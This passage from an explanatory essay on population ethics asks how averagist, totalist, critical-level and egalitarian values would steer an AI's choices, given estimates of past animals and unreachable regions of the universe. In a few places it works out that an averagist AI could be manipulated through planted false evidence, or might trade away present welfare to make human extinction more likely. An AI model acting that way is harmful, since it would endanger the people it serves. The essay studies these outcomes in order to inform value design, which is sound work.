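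The result covers averagism, variable value views, geometric rank weights and critical-level views with a positive c. Maximin violates Mere Addition without implying the Sadistic Conclusion, because once one person has been added at a given level, adding more at that level never makes the population worse. The result favours totalism and the forms of prioritarianism on which a life at 0 adds nothing, though both imply the Repugnant Conclusion. It doesn't favour additive values in general, since critical-level views are also additive. The result is also weaker than Strong Sadistic Addition, because the bad lives may be only slightly worse than nothing. The economist Walter Bossert, who defends critical-level views, accepts the Sadistic Conclusion because he finds neither addition attractive in the first place.

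Bossert and colleagues proved that variable value principles that avoid the Repugnant Conclusion imply the Sadistic Conclusion, given a mild condition on how the principles behave in the limit. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) argues that some rankings can avoid both while satisfying standard axioms. But it defines the Repugnant Conclusion as a comparison between whole populations, and a ranking can avoid that version and still imply Repugnant Addition, as averagism does.

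### Exploitation from Andromeda

Values that depend on bystanders also let other agents influence whoever holds them. In an example from Tarsney and Thomas, everyone in the Milky Way is an averagist and everyone in Andromeda is a totalist. The two galaxies can exchange messages but cannot otherwise interact. The Andromedans create an astronomical number of small, short-lived animals with bland experiences and welfare close to zero, and send proof of this. The averagists now have a large background population whose average welfare is near zero, so they have to act like totalists.

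In the earlier choice between helping ten billion people and creating a trillion, ten billion of these animals would be enough to switch an averagist AI from helping to creating, if we ignore the Andromedans' own welfare. Total welfare would be about 75 times as high as if the AI had helped, and the Andromedans would use only the resources needed to make the animals. But average welfare would be 1.48 instead of 2, so by averagist standards the outcome would be worse than if the Andromedans had done nothing. Averagism can therefore be self-defeating, because totalists have a reason to lower the average when there are averagists to influence.

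Agents with separable values are immune to this trick, but Tarsney and Thomas do not consider this a strong reason to reject non-separable values, because nearly every agent can be exploited in some way. They cite the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's work on the weaknesses of totalists. A totalist AI might, for instance, give in to someone who threatened to create a trillion miserable lives.

The trick is also much less effective if a large background population already exists. An averagist AI would then already act on a critical-level view, and the Andromedans could only move the critical level. To halve the average welfare of N bystanders, they would have to create another N lives at welfare 0. Deceiving the AI might be much easier, because someone who could plant false evidence about distant populations could change an averagist AI's choices without creating anybody. An AI with additive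 values would have no reason to care about such evidence unless it bore on something the AI could affect. This gives designers a reason to protect the AI's estimates of the background population from tampering, and a modest reason to favour additive values.

### The costs of additive values

Population ethics remains difficult even if we reject averagism. Parfit considered whether lives between zero and some "Valueless Level" might be worth living for the people who live them but not make the outcome better. An additive view could include this idea by making f flat over that range. It would then avoid both the Repugnant Conclusion and the Strong Sadistic Conclusion, but raising someone's welfare within the range would not improve the sum.

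The view would also have a new problem. Suppose that in an enormous future population, for every person whose life is worse than nothing, ten billion people have lives just below the Valueless Level. The view would count this future as worse than having no future people, because it would count only the suffering. Lowering the level makes this conclusion less absurd, but then enough lives barely above the level, and so barely worth living, could outweigh ten billion excellent ones.

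Tarsney and Thomas mention two other ways for broadly additive views to escape both conclusions. The first is to leave some populations unranked, but an AI with such values would need a further rule for choosing between unranked options. The second is to count some good lives as better than any number of lesser ones, but an AI with those values might give up any number of lesser lives for a tiny chance of creating one of the best.

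These difficulties give averagists some room to reply. In *A Defence of Average Utilitarianism*, Pressman (2015) starts from the observation that every theory of population ethics seems to have unpalatable implications. Philosophers had nearly agreed that averagism was absurd, but Pressman argues that it is the theory we should accept. Grill, who cites Pressman as a notable exception to that consensus, agrees that averaging should not be dismissed completely.

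The appeal to shared difficulties works best as a reply to Repugnant Addition and Strong Sadistic Addition, since any standard additive view has a counterpart to one of them. It is a weaker reply to the Egyptology objection. Totalists may have to accept a vast population of barely good lives, but they can decide whether a child's life would make the world better without knowing how the ancient Egyptians lived.

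## How large the background is, and what that does to the value of preventing extinction

A totalist AI could ignore the people and animals its choices don't affect, such as the ancient Egyptians, but an averagist AI would need at least a rough count of them. The count determines how closely the averagist AI's choices follow a critical-level view, and therefore how much it would give up to prevent human extinction. Tarsney and Thomas put a fairly firm lower limit on the number of people and animals in Earth's past. Life elsewhere might add far more, but nobody knows how much of it there is.

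### Past lives on Earth

About 10¹¹ humans have ever lived, more than ten times the number alive today. Counting animals raises the total enormously. At least 10¹¹ wild mammals are alive now, and Tarsney and Thomas assume that there were about as many at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago. This is cautious, because humans have displaced so much wildlife. By one estimate they cite, the total mass of wild mammals fell by half during the twentieth century alone. They also assume that one mammal in ten dies each year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about ten years. Most species have higher death rates, especially among the newborn, so the true number of past mammals is probably larger than the result:

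10¹¹ mammals × 0.1 deaths per mammal per year × 6.6 × 10⁷ years = 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals.

The same calculation for all vertebrates, most of which are fish, gives 5 × 10²⁰, based on at least 10¹³ alive at a time over 500 million years. Insects and other invertebrates would add more if any of them are welfare subjects.

Some readers of Tarsney and Thomas's paper objected that a mouse should not count as much as a person. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has suggested a weight of 1/50 for a mouse. An averagist AI that adopted this weight would count a mouse at welfare 10 as a fiftieth of a life at welfare 10, both when adding up welfare and when counting lives. If mice are typical mammals, the 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals would then count as about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ lives.

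Weighting animals by lifespan and by the number of neurons in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, reduces the figure much further. The death rate no longer matters, because ten mice that live for a year each count as much as one that lives for ten years. With 10¹¹ mammals alive at a time, 66 million years contain 6.6 × 10¹⁸ years of mammalian life. That equals 6.6 × 10¹⁶ human lifetimes of a generous 100 years each. Humans have about 2,875 times as many cortical neurons as mice, and dividing by that number leaves 2.3 × 10¹³, which Tarsney and Thomas round down to 10¹³.

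Weighting lives by lifespan is natural if each stage of a life is what ultimately matters, and weighting them by neuron count might make sense if sentience comes in degrees that depend on brain size. But Tarsney and Thomas point out that unequal weights seem to conflict with the ideal of giving everyone's welfare equal consideration. Neuron counts are also hard to apply to fish, which have no cortex like a mammal's, so a designer would have to leave fish out or find another measure.

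Even the smallest of these animal populations is a thousand times the number of people alive today. A designer who gave animals no weight would still count 10¹¹ past humans. Most of the difference between 10¹¹ and 5 × 10²⁰ comes from moral disagreement about how much weight to give animals, so better fossil evidence would do little to reduce it.

The future population could be larger than any of these. If ten billion people live at a time, for a century each, until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in about a billion years, there will be 10¹⁷ of them. That is fewer than the number of past mammals if every mammal counts equally, but ten thousand times the 10¹³ that remain after weighting. If humanity instead settles space and runs digital minds on a huge scale, Nick Bostrom estimates that it could support 10⁵⁴ years of human-like experience, enough for 10⁵² lives of a hundred years. That is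 2 × 10³¹ future lives for every vertebrate in Earth's past, so only life elsewhere could make the background comparably large.

### How much of the universe is out of reach

Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that a light signal sent today, and therefore any influence of ours, can reach only the roughly 20 billion galaxies now within 16.5 billion light years. The space between us and more distant galaxies is expanding too fast for light to cross. Astronomers can see out to 46.4 billion light years, a region containing roughly 400 billion galaxies, because the light now arriving from its edge set out when everything was much closer together. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already so far away that we will never see them as they are today.

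Ord notes that a civilisation whose fastest spacecraft travelled at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter as light can, or about 20 million galaxies.

The universe continues beyond what we can see, and measurements of its curvature give some idea of how far. If space curves back on itself, like a three-dimensional version of the surface of a sphere, its volume is finite, and the slighter the curvature, the larger the volume. Since nobody has convincingly detected such curvature, Tarsney and Thomas infer that the whole universe is at least 7.7 times as large as the observable part. The observable part is 20 times as large as the region we could affect, so the whole is at least 154 times as large as that region.

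The study they cite for this, Vardanyan, Trotta and Silk (2011), *Applications of Bayesian model averaging to the curvature and size*, gives a considerably higher lower limit of 251 observable universes, at 99 per cent probability. That would make the whole about 5,000 times as large as the reachable part. The limit is so high partly because the calculation gives substantial probability to flat or nearly flat universes, whose volume is infinite or enormous. An earlier paper by the same team, *How flat can you get?* (2009), compared flat, open and closed universes and found a lower limit of about 5 observable universes, or 100 times the reachable part, for the closed case alone. The figure of 154 is therefore a reasonable middle value, but it depends on assumptions about which universes were plausible before anyone took measurements.

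It also depends on an assumption about shape. Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Topology of the Universe* that curvature alone does not determine how large the universe is. Even perfectly flat space can be finite if it wraps around, so that someone who travels far enough in one direction returns to the starting point. In a small universe of this kind, the oldest light in the sky would show matching circles in different directions. Searches have found no such circles, which implies that the shortest route around the universe and back to Earth is at least 98.5 per cent of the diameter of the sphere from which that light comes, with a possible exception for routes near the plane of our galaxy.

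This limit implies that most of the universe is out of reach. If no route from Earth around the universe and back is shorter than the limit, a ball around Earth with a radius of about 44 billion light years contains no place twice, and its volume is about 19 times that of the reachable region. So at least about 95 per cent of galaxies are beyond our influence, whatever shape the universe has, and over 99 per cent are if the universe is 154 times as large as the reachable region.

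Recent measurements give weak evidence that the universe is larger still. Turner, Dhawan and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe*, compared the distances of exploding stars with the expansion history recorded by DESI, a survey of millions of galaxies. Their results mildly favour an "open" universe, which curves the opposite way from a sphere and in its simplest form is infinite. But the preference weakens when they leave out the nearer stars, and it disappears with one of their three star catalogues. *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) finds that DESI's data alone are consistent with flat space, and that adding measurements of the oldest light produces a modest preference for an open universe.

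The size of the reachable region is less certain than it was when Ord calculated it. Ord assumed that dark energy, the unexplained component that makes the universe's expansion accelerate, has a constant density. DESI's data suggest that it has recently been weakening. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of a separate 20-year galaxy survey don't quite fit the leading theory of cosmology either. If the expansion continued without accelerating, there would be no fixed limit to how far a signal from Earth could eventually travel, and an AI could influence more of the universe.

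If the expansion reversed, the future would have an end. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, fitted one model of weakening dark energy to the data and found a 93.8 per cent probability that the universe eventually collapses. This figure assumes that the model is right, and the model's single best fit has no collapse. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, describes a collapse as a remote possibility. An early collapse would reduce the number of future people but not the number of past animals, so the background would be relatively larger. Gialamas's analysis gives no date for a collapse.

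### Whether anyone lives there

If life arises independently in many places, and about equally often everywhere, a universe 154 times the size of its reachable part has over 99 per cent of its life in the background. The same holds for civilisations that spread through space, so however large humanity's future might be, many others of similar size would lie beyond its influence. Tarsney and Thomas call the existence of such civilisations "entirely speculative" and are much less confident in it than in their count of past mammals.

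A universe of that minimum size contains about three trillion galaxies. If civilisations arise in fewer than one galaxy in several trillion, ours could easily be the only one. Our own existence is little evidence against this, since people would find themselves on an inhabited planet however rare such planets were.

The actual universe may be much larger than the minimum. Inflation is the theory that the universe expanded very rapidly in its first moments. Tarsney and Thomas quote the physicist Brian Greene, who notes that in many versions of the theory, our accessible region takes up a far smaller share of the whole universe than one sand grain does of the Earth. That implies a universe more than 10³⁰ times the size of the accessible part. Even if only one galaxy in 10²⁰ ever produced a civilisation, such a universe would contain about 10²⁰ civilisations. Moorhouse and MacAskill base their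 view that other civilisations are numerous on this kind of reasoning. However, nobody has a reliable estimate of how large the universe is or how rare civilisations are.

Some alien civilisations would be more than background, because they could compete with us for galaxies and so shrink the future that an AI could bring about. Ord calculates that a civilisation starting today within 33 billion light years of us, twice the radius of the region we can reach, might reach some of the same galaxies as we could. One starting today beyond that distance can never affect anything that we can affect.

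### How much welfare to give up for a safer future

Tarsney and Thomas use these numbers to work out how much an averagist should sacrifice to reduce the risk of existential catastrophe, meaning an event, such as human extinction, that drastically reduces the number of future people. They define an exchange rate, δw/δp, where δp is a small reduction in the probability of catastrophe and δw is the loss of average welfare among present people that would exactly cancel the benefit of that reduction. The higher the rate, the more present welfare an averagist should give up for the same reduction in risk.

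Let C be the present generation, with average welfare w, and let F be the future people who will exist only if there is no catastrophe, with average welfare u. The background Z has average welfare c. Catastrophe has probability p. The average welfare of everyone who ever lives is then

- with a catastrophe, A₀ = (|C|w + |Z|c) / (|C| + |Z|)
- without one, A₁ = (|F|u + |C|w + |Z|c) / (|F| + |C| + |Z|).

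An AI that maximises expected average welfare values its prospects at pA₀ + (1 − p)A₁. Lowering the risk by δp adds δp × (A₁ − A₀). Lowering present welfare by δw subtracts δw × |C| × [p / (|C| + |Z|) + (1 − p) / (|F| + |C| + |Z|)]. Setting the gain equal to the loss and simplifying gives

δw/δp = |F| × [|Z|(u − c) + |C|(u − w)] / (|C| × [p|F| + |C| + |Z|]).

On the critical-level view that averagism approaches, the rate is |F|(u − c) / |C|, which grows in proportion to the number of future people.

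Tarsney and Thomas assume 10¹⁰ present people (|C|) at welfare 1, 10¹⁷ future people (|F|) at welfare 2, a background population at welfare 0, and an even chance of catastrophe. The averagist formula then behaves in one of three ways, depending on the size of the background.

With no background, the rate is close to (u − w)/p, which is 2. Preventing the catastrophe raises the average from 1 to about 2. The sacrifice lowers the average noticeably only if the catastrophe happens, because otherwise the 10¹⁷ later people dilute its effect almost to nothing. The number of future people has almost no effect on the rate.

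If the background is much larger than the present generation but much smaller than the future one, the rate is close to (|Z|/|C|) × (u − c)/p, which still does not depend on the number of future people. Survival still raises the average to almost 2, but now from about 0, and the bystanders reduce the sacrifice's effect on the average even if there is a catastrophe. With 10¹³ bystanders, a thousand for each present person, the rate is about 4,000.

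If the background is also much larger than the future population, it dilutes the benefit of survival and the cost of the sacrifice equally, whether or not there is a catastrophe. The probability p therefore drops out, and the rate approaches the critical-level figure of 2 × 10⁷. The table applies the formula to the populations estimated above and to a future of 10⁵² people.

| Background, all at welfare 0 | Size | Rate with 10¹⁷ future people | Rate with 10⁵² future people |
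|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Past humans only | 10¹¹ | 42 | 42 |
| Past mammals, weighted by lifespan and neurons | 10¹³ | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Past mammals, at 1/50 each | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 4.2 × 10⁶ | 5.3 × 10⁶ |
| Past mammals, counted equally | 6.6 × 10¹⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁷ | 2.6 × 10⁸ |
| Past vertebrates, rounded down | 10²⁰ | 2 × 10⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Critical-level view, for comparison | any | 2 × 10⁷ | 2 × 10⁴² |

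Suppose that a safety measure would reduce present people's welfare by 1 per cent. At a rate of 2, it is worth adopting only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least half a percentage point. At a rate of 4,000, a reduction of one in 400,000 is enough, and at 2 × 10⁷ the threshold falls to one in two billion. If the measure lowered the risk by one in a million, an averagist AI that weighted mammals by lifespan and neuron count would reject it. An averagist AI that counted all mammals equally would adopt it, and so would an AI with the critical-level view.

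The background also changes which futures are worth protecting. Suppose future people would have welfare 0.9, slightly less than people today. Without a background, the rate is about −0.2, so an averagist AI would consider survival a loss and would give up something to make extinction more likely. With 10¹³ bystanders at 0, the rate is about 1,800, because the AI now compares future people with the bystanders instead of the present generation.

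The rates depend on how averagism handles risk, which the convergence theorems do not specify. Tarsney and Thomas assume that the AI maximises expected value. Cardinal convergence is then enough to make the two views agree about gambles when the background is large enough. They defend the assumption as a natural default, since no alternative for averagism is widely accepted.

With smaller backgrounds, expected averagism oddly implies that the safer the world already is, the more an AI would sacrifice for each further unit of safety, because the sacrifice is more likely to be averaged over the many future people. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent instead of 50, the rate rises from 2 to about 100 with no background, and from 4,000 to about 198,000 with 10¹³ bystanders. Tarsney and Thomas mention an alternative rule that divides expected total welfare by the expected number of lives.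 This replaces p with 1 − p in the formula, so it gives the same figures when the chances are even. At a risk of 1 per cent, its rate is only about 1 with no background and about 2,000 with 10¹³ bystanders. With 10²⁰ bystanders and 10¹⁷ future people, both rules give about 2 × 10⁷ at either level of risk.

### Modest choices and enormous ones

Even if the background is much larger than today's population, it may be tiny compared with the future an AI could shape. For a health policy that affects a million people, the 10¹¹ humans who have ever lived are a background 100,000 times as large as the foreground. By the rule of thumb from the derivation, averagism should then match the critical-level view's ratios to within about one part in 100,000. If a choice affects all ten billion people alive today, a background of past humans alone leaves a discrepancy of up to about a tenth, and adding just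 the heavily weighted mammals reduces it to about a thousandth. Convergence is therefore well supported for choices on this scale, without assuming that aliens exist.

For a future of 10¹⁷ people on Earth, the averagist exchange rate is 93 per cent of the critical-level rate if all past mammals count equally, but 0.02 per cent if they count in proportion to lifespan and number of neurons.

A future of 10⁵² digital people would far outnumber Earth's past animals, however we count them. With 10²⁰ bystanders, an averagist AI would accept a 1 per cent loss of present welfare to lower the risk of extinction by one in four trillion, so it would still care about extinction far more than most people do. But a critical-level AI would trade present welfare for lower risk at a rate 5 × 10³¹ times as high. The two AIs might agree about every safety measure now under discussion and still disagree about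 gambles with much smaller chances of success.

Alien animals probably could not close this gap in a universe of the minimum size. Ord estimates that between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars are within reach, so a universe 154 times as large has at most about 1.5 × 10²⁵ stars. Even if every star had a planet with as many past vertebrates as Earth, there would be fewer than 10⁴⁶ animals, which is less than a millionth of 10⁵². If the future held only the 10³² people considered earlier, the animals would match the foreground if one star in several hundred billion had such a planet.

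Other civilisations as large as our own largest possible future would make a much greater difference. If just one existed beyond our reach, with as many people as our own future could contain and an average welfare of 0, the averagist exchange rate would rise to two-thirds of the critical-level rate. With 18 of them it would be 97 per cent, and with 153 it would be 99.7 per cent. So for the largest choices, it matters little whether the universe is 19 or 154 times the size of its reachable part. Convergence depends mainly on whether even a few such large civilisations exist beyond our reach, and there is no direct evidence that any do.

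## Which disagreements survive

When the background population is large, averagism uses its average welfare as the critical level, so it approaches totalism only if that average is zero. If the average is 10, averagism counts a new life at welfare 6 as a loss of 4 units, while totalism counts it as a gain of 6. Adding more bystanders at welfare 10 does not remove this disagreement.

In the example of Ann, Ben and Cleo, averagism gives the totalist order B, C, A only if the average welfare of the large background population is below 3. If the average is between 3 and 12, the order is B, A, C. If it is above 12, the order is A, B, C, the same as with no background population.

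Averagism and totalism always agree when every option contains the same number of lives. They still disagree about adding or removing any life whose welfare is between zero and the average welfare of the background population.

### One choice, two backgrounds

An AI can either raise ten billion people from welfare 1 to 2 or create a trillion new people at 1.5. The table shows how much each option improves on doing nothing when the background population is vast and everyone in it has the same welfare. The numbers are in units of ten billion and can be compared only within a cell.

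| View | Background at 0: raise, create | Background at 1.6: raise, create |
|---|---|---|
| Averagism | 1, 150 | 1, −10 |
| Totalism | 1, 150 | 1, 150 |
| Prioritarianism, f(w) = √w | 0.41, 122 | 0.41, 122 |
| Egalitarianism, penalty subtracted from total, α = ¼ | 0.5, 75 | 1.1, 145 |
| Egalitarianism, penalty subtracted from average, α = ¼ | 0.5, 75 | 1.1, −15 |

When background welfare is 0, all five views favour creating the trillion people. When it is 1.6, averagism counts each new life as a loss of 0.1 and favours improving the existing lives instead. The egalitarian view that starts from average welfare also favours improving existing lives, while the one that starts from total welfare still favours creating the new people, as totalism does.

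The averagist AI switches from creating new lives to raising the existing people when the background's average passes 1.49. Between 1.49 and 1.5, it still prefers creating the new lives to doing nothing. Above 1.5, it would rather do nothing than create them. The background doesn't have to be vast for it to reach that verdict. If the background people are at 1.6, any number of them above 50 billion is enough, which is fewer than the number of humans who have ever lived.

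If average welfare in the background population were 3, an averagist would consider creating the trillion people 150 times as bad as helping the existing people would be good, while a totalist would consider creating them 150 times as good as helping the existing people.

A slightly negative average produces a different disagreement. If the background averages −0.1, averagism counts adding a life at −0.05 as an improvement, even though that life is worse than nothing for whoever lives it. Creating a trillion such lives would then be five times as good as raising ten billion people from 1 to 2. An averagist AI would create them instead of helping the ten billion if there were more than about 515 billion bystanders, and mammals alone probably exceed that number even when they count for much less than humans. A totalist AI would refuse to create them even if the only alternative were to do nothing.

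### A background of short-lived animals

What an averagist AI would do therefore depends largely on the average welfare of the background. Tarsney and Thomas warn that any claim about this average is enormously speculative, but they find two hypotheses especially plausible. The first is that the background consists mainly of small animals, on Earth or elsewhere, most of which die young, so average lifetime welfare is probably close to zero. The second is that the average is negative, at least if welfare consists of pleasure and suffering. For this they cite the philosopher Oscar Horta and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng.

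Horta (2010) argues in *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes* that when people think of wild animals, they picture adult tigers and elephants, which are unrepresentative. Most animals belong to species that produce huge numbers of offspring and invest little in each. A bullfrog, for example, lays between 6,000 and 20,000 eggs at a time. In a stable population, only about enough young survive to replace the adults, and most of the others starve or are eaten. Horta concludes that the great majority of sentient animals suffer significantly and have little or no happiness in their lives.

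Horta illustrates the scale with the Atlantic cod of the Gulf of Maine. He assumes that a million cod each lay two million eggs and that one egg in ten becomes a young fish. He also assumes a one in ten chance that these young fish are sentient, and that, if they are, each suffers for ten seconds before it dies. The expected suffering from one round of reproduction is then 200 billion seconds, or more than 6,300 years.

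Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, reply that Horta leaves out the survivors. For a single cod, the same assumptions give 200,000 seconds (about 2.3 days) of suffering. But two of its offspring survive on average, and each lives for 16 years. Browning and Veit rate the suffering at the maximum of 100 and the survivors' lives at a barely positive 0.1. Multiplying each rating by the number of days gives about 230 units of suffering and 1,170 units of positive welfare, which is about five times as much. (They put the ratio at more than eight, which does not follow from their figures.) The result depends on the assumed 0.1, which nobody has measured. Still, the calculation shows that suffering need not outweigh happiness overall, even if most individual animals have bad lives.

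An averagist AI needs to know the average welfare per life, and the cod example suggests that this is close to zero whichever side is right about wild animals. On these numbers, about 200,000 young fish have a combined net welfare of roughly 940 units, an average of 0.005 each. If the survivors' lives were neutral, the average would be −0.001. By comparison, a person who lived for 80 years at the surviving cod's barely positive level would have a lifetime welfare of about 2,900. If most of the background population resembles the cod, averagism is therefore close to totalism about human lives, and the dispute over wild animals affects only whether averagism's critical level is just above or just below zero.

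This conclusion assumes that each animal counts as one life. A designer who weighted lives by their length, as in the lowest estimate of past mammals, would in effect average over days. If the young cod live only for their ten seconds of suffering, the average day in the example has a welfare of 0.08, close to the survivors' 0.1. Short lives would no longer pull the average towards zero. So how we count animals can affect the critical level, as well as greatly affecting the size of the background.

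Averagist and totalist AIs would still clearly disagree about decisions affecting wild animals themselves, even if the averagist's critical level is near zero. An AI might have to decide whether to clear a forest, which would prevent many animals from being born. Browning and Veit note that some writers consider land clearing an improvement if the animals' lives are bad overall. A totalist AI would agree in that case, if it considered nothing else, and would want to keep the forest if the lives were good overall. But if the background consists of similar animals, an averagist AI would be nearly indifferent, because the forest animals' welfare would be close to its critical level.

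### Ng's model and its correction

The other work cited for a negative average is weaker evidence. Ng (1995) used an evolutionary model to argue that suffering should exceed enjoyment in nature. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom*, found an error in the model. The corrected model doesn't show which of the two is greater.

The model assumes that feelings have a biological cost and that natural selection favours the greatest contrast between the enjoyment of success and the suffering of failure. Let n be the number of animals that fail to reproduce for each one that succeeds, and let M be the amount that the average animal can spend on feelings. In their illustration, spending C on a feeling produces an intensity of ln(αC + 1), where α is a constant, so each further unit of spending adds less. Selection then maximises

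ln(αC_E + 1) + ln(αC_S + 1), subject to M = (C_E + nC_S) / (n + 1),

where C_E is spent on enjoyment after success and C_S on suffering after failure. Since failure is more common than success, intense suffering uses up more of the budget, and selection makes it milder. The answer to which predominates depends on whether it becomes mild enough to offset its frequency.

When there are nine failures for every success and αM is 1, the successful animal has an enjoyment of 2.3 and the nine others have a suffering of about 0.1 each, or 0.95 in total, so enjoyment outweighs suffering. When αM is 9, the successful animal's enjoyment is 3.9 and the others' suffering is 1.7 each, or 15.4 in total, which is about four times the enjoyment. Groff and Ng therefore suggest that the balance may lean more towards suffering in animals with more intense experiences.

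*How much do wild animals suffer* (Freitas-Groff 2019), a summary by the paper's first author, stresses that the correction does not show that enjoyment predominates. It adds that many writings cite the 1995 paper as support for the conclusion that suffering predominates, often through several other works that all rely on it.

*Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* (2026) warns against relying on the corrected argument either. A baby sea turtle will probably die soon, but one that survives may live for another 50 to 80 years and benefit throughout from having learned to avoid injury. There is therefore little selection pressure to reduce pain in the young, since only survivors reproduce. Hunger cannot weaken just because it is common, because an animal that got used to it would stop looking for food. The essay also points out that an animal in chronic pain can often still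 reproduce, whereas one in constant bliss would probably neglect what it must do to survive.

Browning and Veit give reasons to doubt that the average is negative. Experiments with rats exposed to cats suggest that fear can suppress pain, so death by predation may hurt less than it appears to. Eating, resting, exploring and playing are probably pleasant, and merely being alive may be mildly pleasant too. Very young animals may also be less sentient than adults. A review quoted by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that animal welfare science has studied negative experiences at the expense of positive ones, which may partly explain the lack of evidence for happiness. Browning and Veit and the 2026 essay both conclude that progress depends on studying actual animals. It is not yet known whether the average is positive or negative, but the evidence that it is negative is weaker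 than when Ng and Horta wrote.

### A background of advanced civilisations

Tarsney and Thomas's other hypothesis is that most of the background population belongs to advanced alien civilisations, which have grown enormous through space settlement or other technology. They write that "all bets are off" about the welfare of these populations, citing Toby Ord's work for the possibility that it is very high and work by Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor for the possibility that it is very low. A single civilisation of 10⁵² people would outnumber Earth's past vertebrates so greatly that the animals' welfare would hardly affect the average.

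This uncertainty can reverse the averagist case for preventing extinction. In the earlier calculation, with future people at welfare 2 and a very large background at 0, the exchange rate between present welfare and the risk of catastrophe was 2 × 10⁷. If the background were at 2.5 instead, the rate would be −5 × 10⁶, so an averagist AI would give up present welfare to make human extinction more likely. A totalist AI's rate would still be 2 × 10⁷. Tarsney and Thomas state that their case for averagist concern about extinction assumes that future people will have above-average welfare.

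The averagist case is also weak if other civilisations live about as well as ours eventually would. If the background population has an average of exactly 2 and is ten times as large as the future population of 10¹⁷, the averagist exchange rate is only about 0.1, because adding our descendants barely changes the average. Discovering many civilisations like our own future one would therefore bring averagism closer to a critical-level view on which our survival hardly matters.

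### The pairs of views that stay apart

Additive views such as totalism and prioritarianism do not converge with each other in a very large universe, because under each view the background population adds the same value to every option. A totalist and a prioritarian who would disagree about a choice if there were no background population still disagree about it however large that population is.

| Pair of views | With a large background | What the remaining gap depends on |
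|---|---|---|
| Averagism and totalism | Agree if the background's average is zero; otherwise disagree about adding lives between zero and that average | The background's average welfare |
| Averagism and a critical-level view with fixed c | Disagree about adding lives between c and the background's average | How far that average is from c |
| Averagism and variable value views | Draw together | Whether g is close to its ceiling at the background's actual size |
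| Egalitarianism with the penalty subtracted from total welfare, and the same view with it subtracted from average welfare | Agree about how to distribute welfare among a fixed number of people; disagree about how good a life must be to be worth adding | The background's average welfare and inequality |
| Egalitarianism with an inequality penalty, and square-root prioritarianism | Both take a prioritarian form, but give different amounts of priority | The background's distribution of welfare, and the designer's choice of α |
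| Rank weights that level off above zero, and totalism | Draw together, except about people worse off than everyone in the background | The lowest welfare level in the background |
| Geometric rank weights and any standard additive view | Grow further apart | The size of the background |
| Totalism, critical-level views and prioritarianism | Disagree exactly as before | The choice of c and f, and no fact about the background |

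Egalitarianism and prioritarianism can disagree in ordinary choices. An AI might be able to raise either one person from welfare 1 to 4 or another from 100 to 104. Totalism favours the better-off person, who gains more. Square-root prioritarianism favours the worse-off person by about five to one. The egalitarian verdict, with the penalty based on average gaps and α = ¼, depends on the bystanders' welfare. If they are all at 0, every unit above 0 has the same weight, so egalitarianism favours the better-off person. If half are at 0 and half at 10, units between 0 and 10 count twice as much as units above 10, so egalitarianism favours the worse-off person.

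Tarsney and Thomas think the background population could well have little inequality, if it consists mostly of small animals with lifetime welfare near zero or of one very equal civilisation. If it is mostly such animals, an AI with this kind of egalitarian values would give no special priority to the worse off among people whose lives are worth living. Someone who chose these values to help the human poor would get an AI that gave them no special priority unless poverty made their lives worse than nothing. A prioritarian specification with a suitable f would avoid this, because its priorities do not depend on the background population.

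### Views that the theorems do not cover

Tarsney and Thomas leave incomplete, intransitive and person-affecting views for future research. An incomplete view leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. *The structure of critical sets* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga 2025) examines theories that assess added lives using an interval of welfare levels instead of a single critical level. Suppose an AI used the interval from 0 to 2 and ranked one option above another only if it was better at every critical level in the interval. The AI could not rank raising the ten billion people's welfare against creating the trillion, because a critical level of 0 favours creating the trillion and a level of 2 favours raising the ten billion's welfare. Each level gives an additive view, so the two options would stay unranked whatever the background population.

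When a set of complete rankings represents an incomplete view, the theorems can often be applied to each ranking separately. This works if the set is finite, because a large enough background exceeds every ranking's threshold, but it can fail if the set is infinite. Suppose an AI ranks one option above another only when every variable value view with g(n) = n / (n + k) and k positive agrees. In the earlier case of adding a life at 0.5 to bystanders at 1, each view opposes the addition once the background is large enough, but no background is large enough for all of them, so the AI never reaches a verdict.

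An intransitive view can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C. No value function can represent such a view, because numbers cannot be ordered that way. For example, an AI might compare populations by total welfare if their averages differ by less than 50, and otherwise by average welfare. It would rank two people at welfare 60 above one at 100, and ten people at 20 above two at 60. But it would rank one person at 100 above ten at 20. A large background population would bring all the averages close together, so this AI would always compare totals and the cycle would disappear. Nobody has proved how many other intransitive views behave this way.

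Person-affecting views hold, roughly, that an outcome is better only if it is better for someone. *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (Frick 2014) defends a related intuition, the asymmetry, on which the misery a life would contain is a reason not to create it, but its happiness is no reason to create it. An AI that followed this intuition would raise the ten billion people whether the background was at 0 or at 1.6, so it would agree with the averagist AI in one case and disagree in the other. It also could not use the theorems' definition of background, which ignores who lives each life. If two policies create different people, a person-affecting view has no shared population to cancel.

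The theorems also take each life's welfare as given, so they cannot settle what welfare is. Two totalist AIs might add up welfare the same way and still disagree about whether a contented life spent among illusions goes well. Such disputes also affect the averagist's critical level. Horta notes that some theorists think early death is bad for an animal because it takes away future goods, apart from any pain. In the cod example, counting each early death as a loss of just 0.01 units would change the average from slightly positive to slightly negative.

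Many moral rules restrict what an agent may do, whatever the outcome. Browning and Veit mention the view that duties not to harm animals outweigh duties to help them, so that destroying a habitat could be wrong even if the animals in it had lives worse than nothing. An AI with such a rule would leave a forest standing, while one without it might clear the land, even if both ranked the outcomes the same way. A larger background population could change how each AI ranked those outcomes, but it would not change which actions each AI's rules permitted.

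## When the AI is unsure how large the background is

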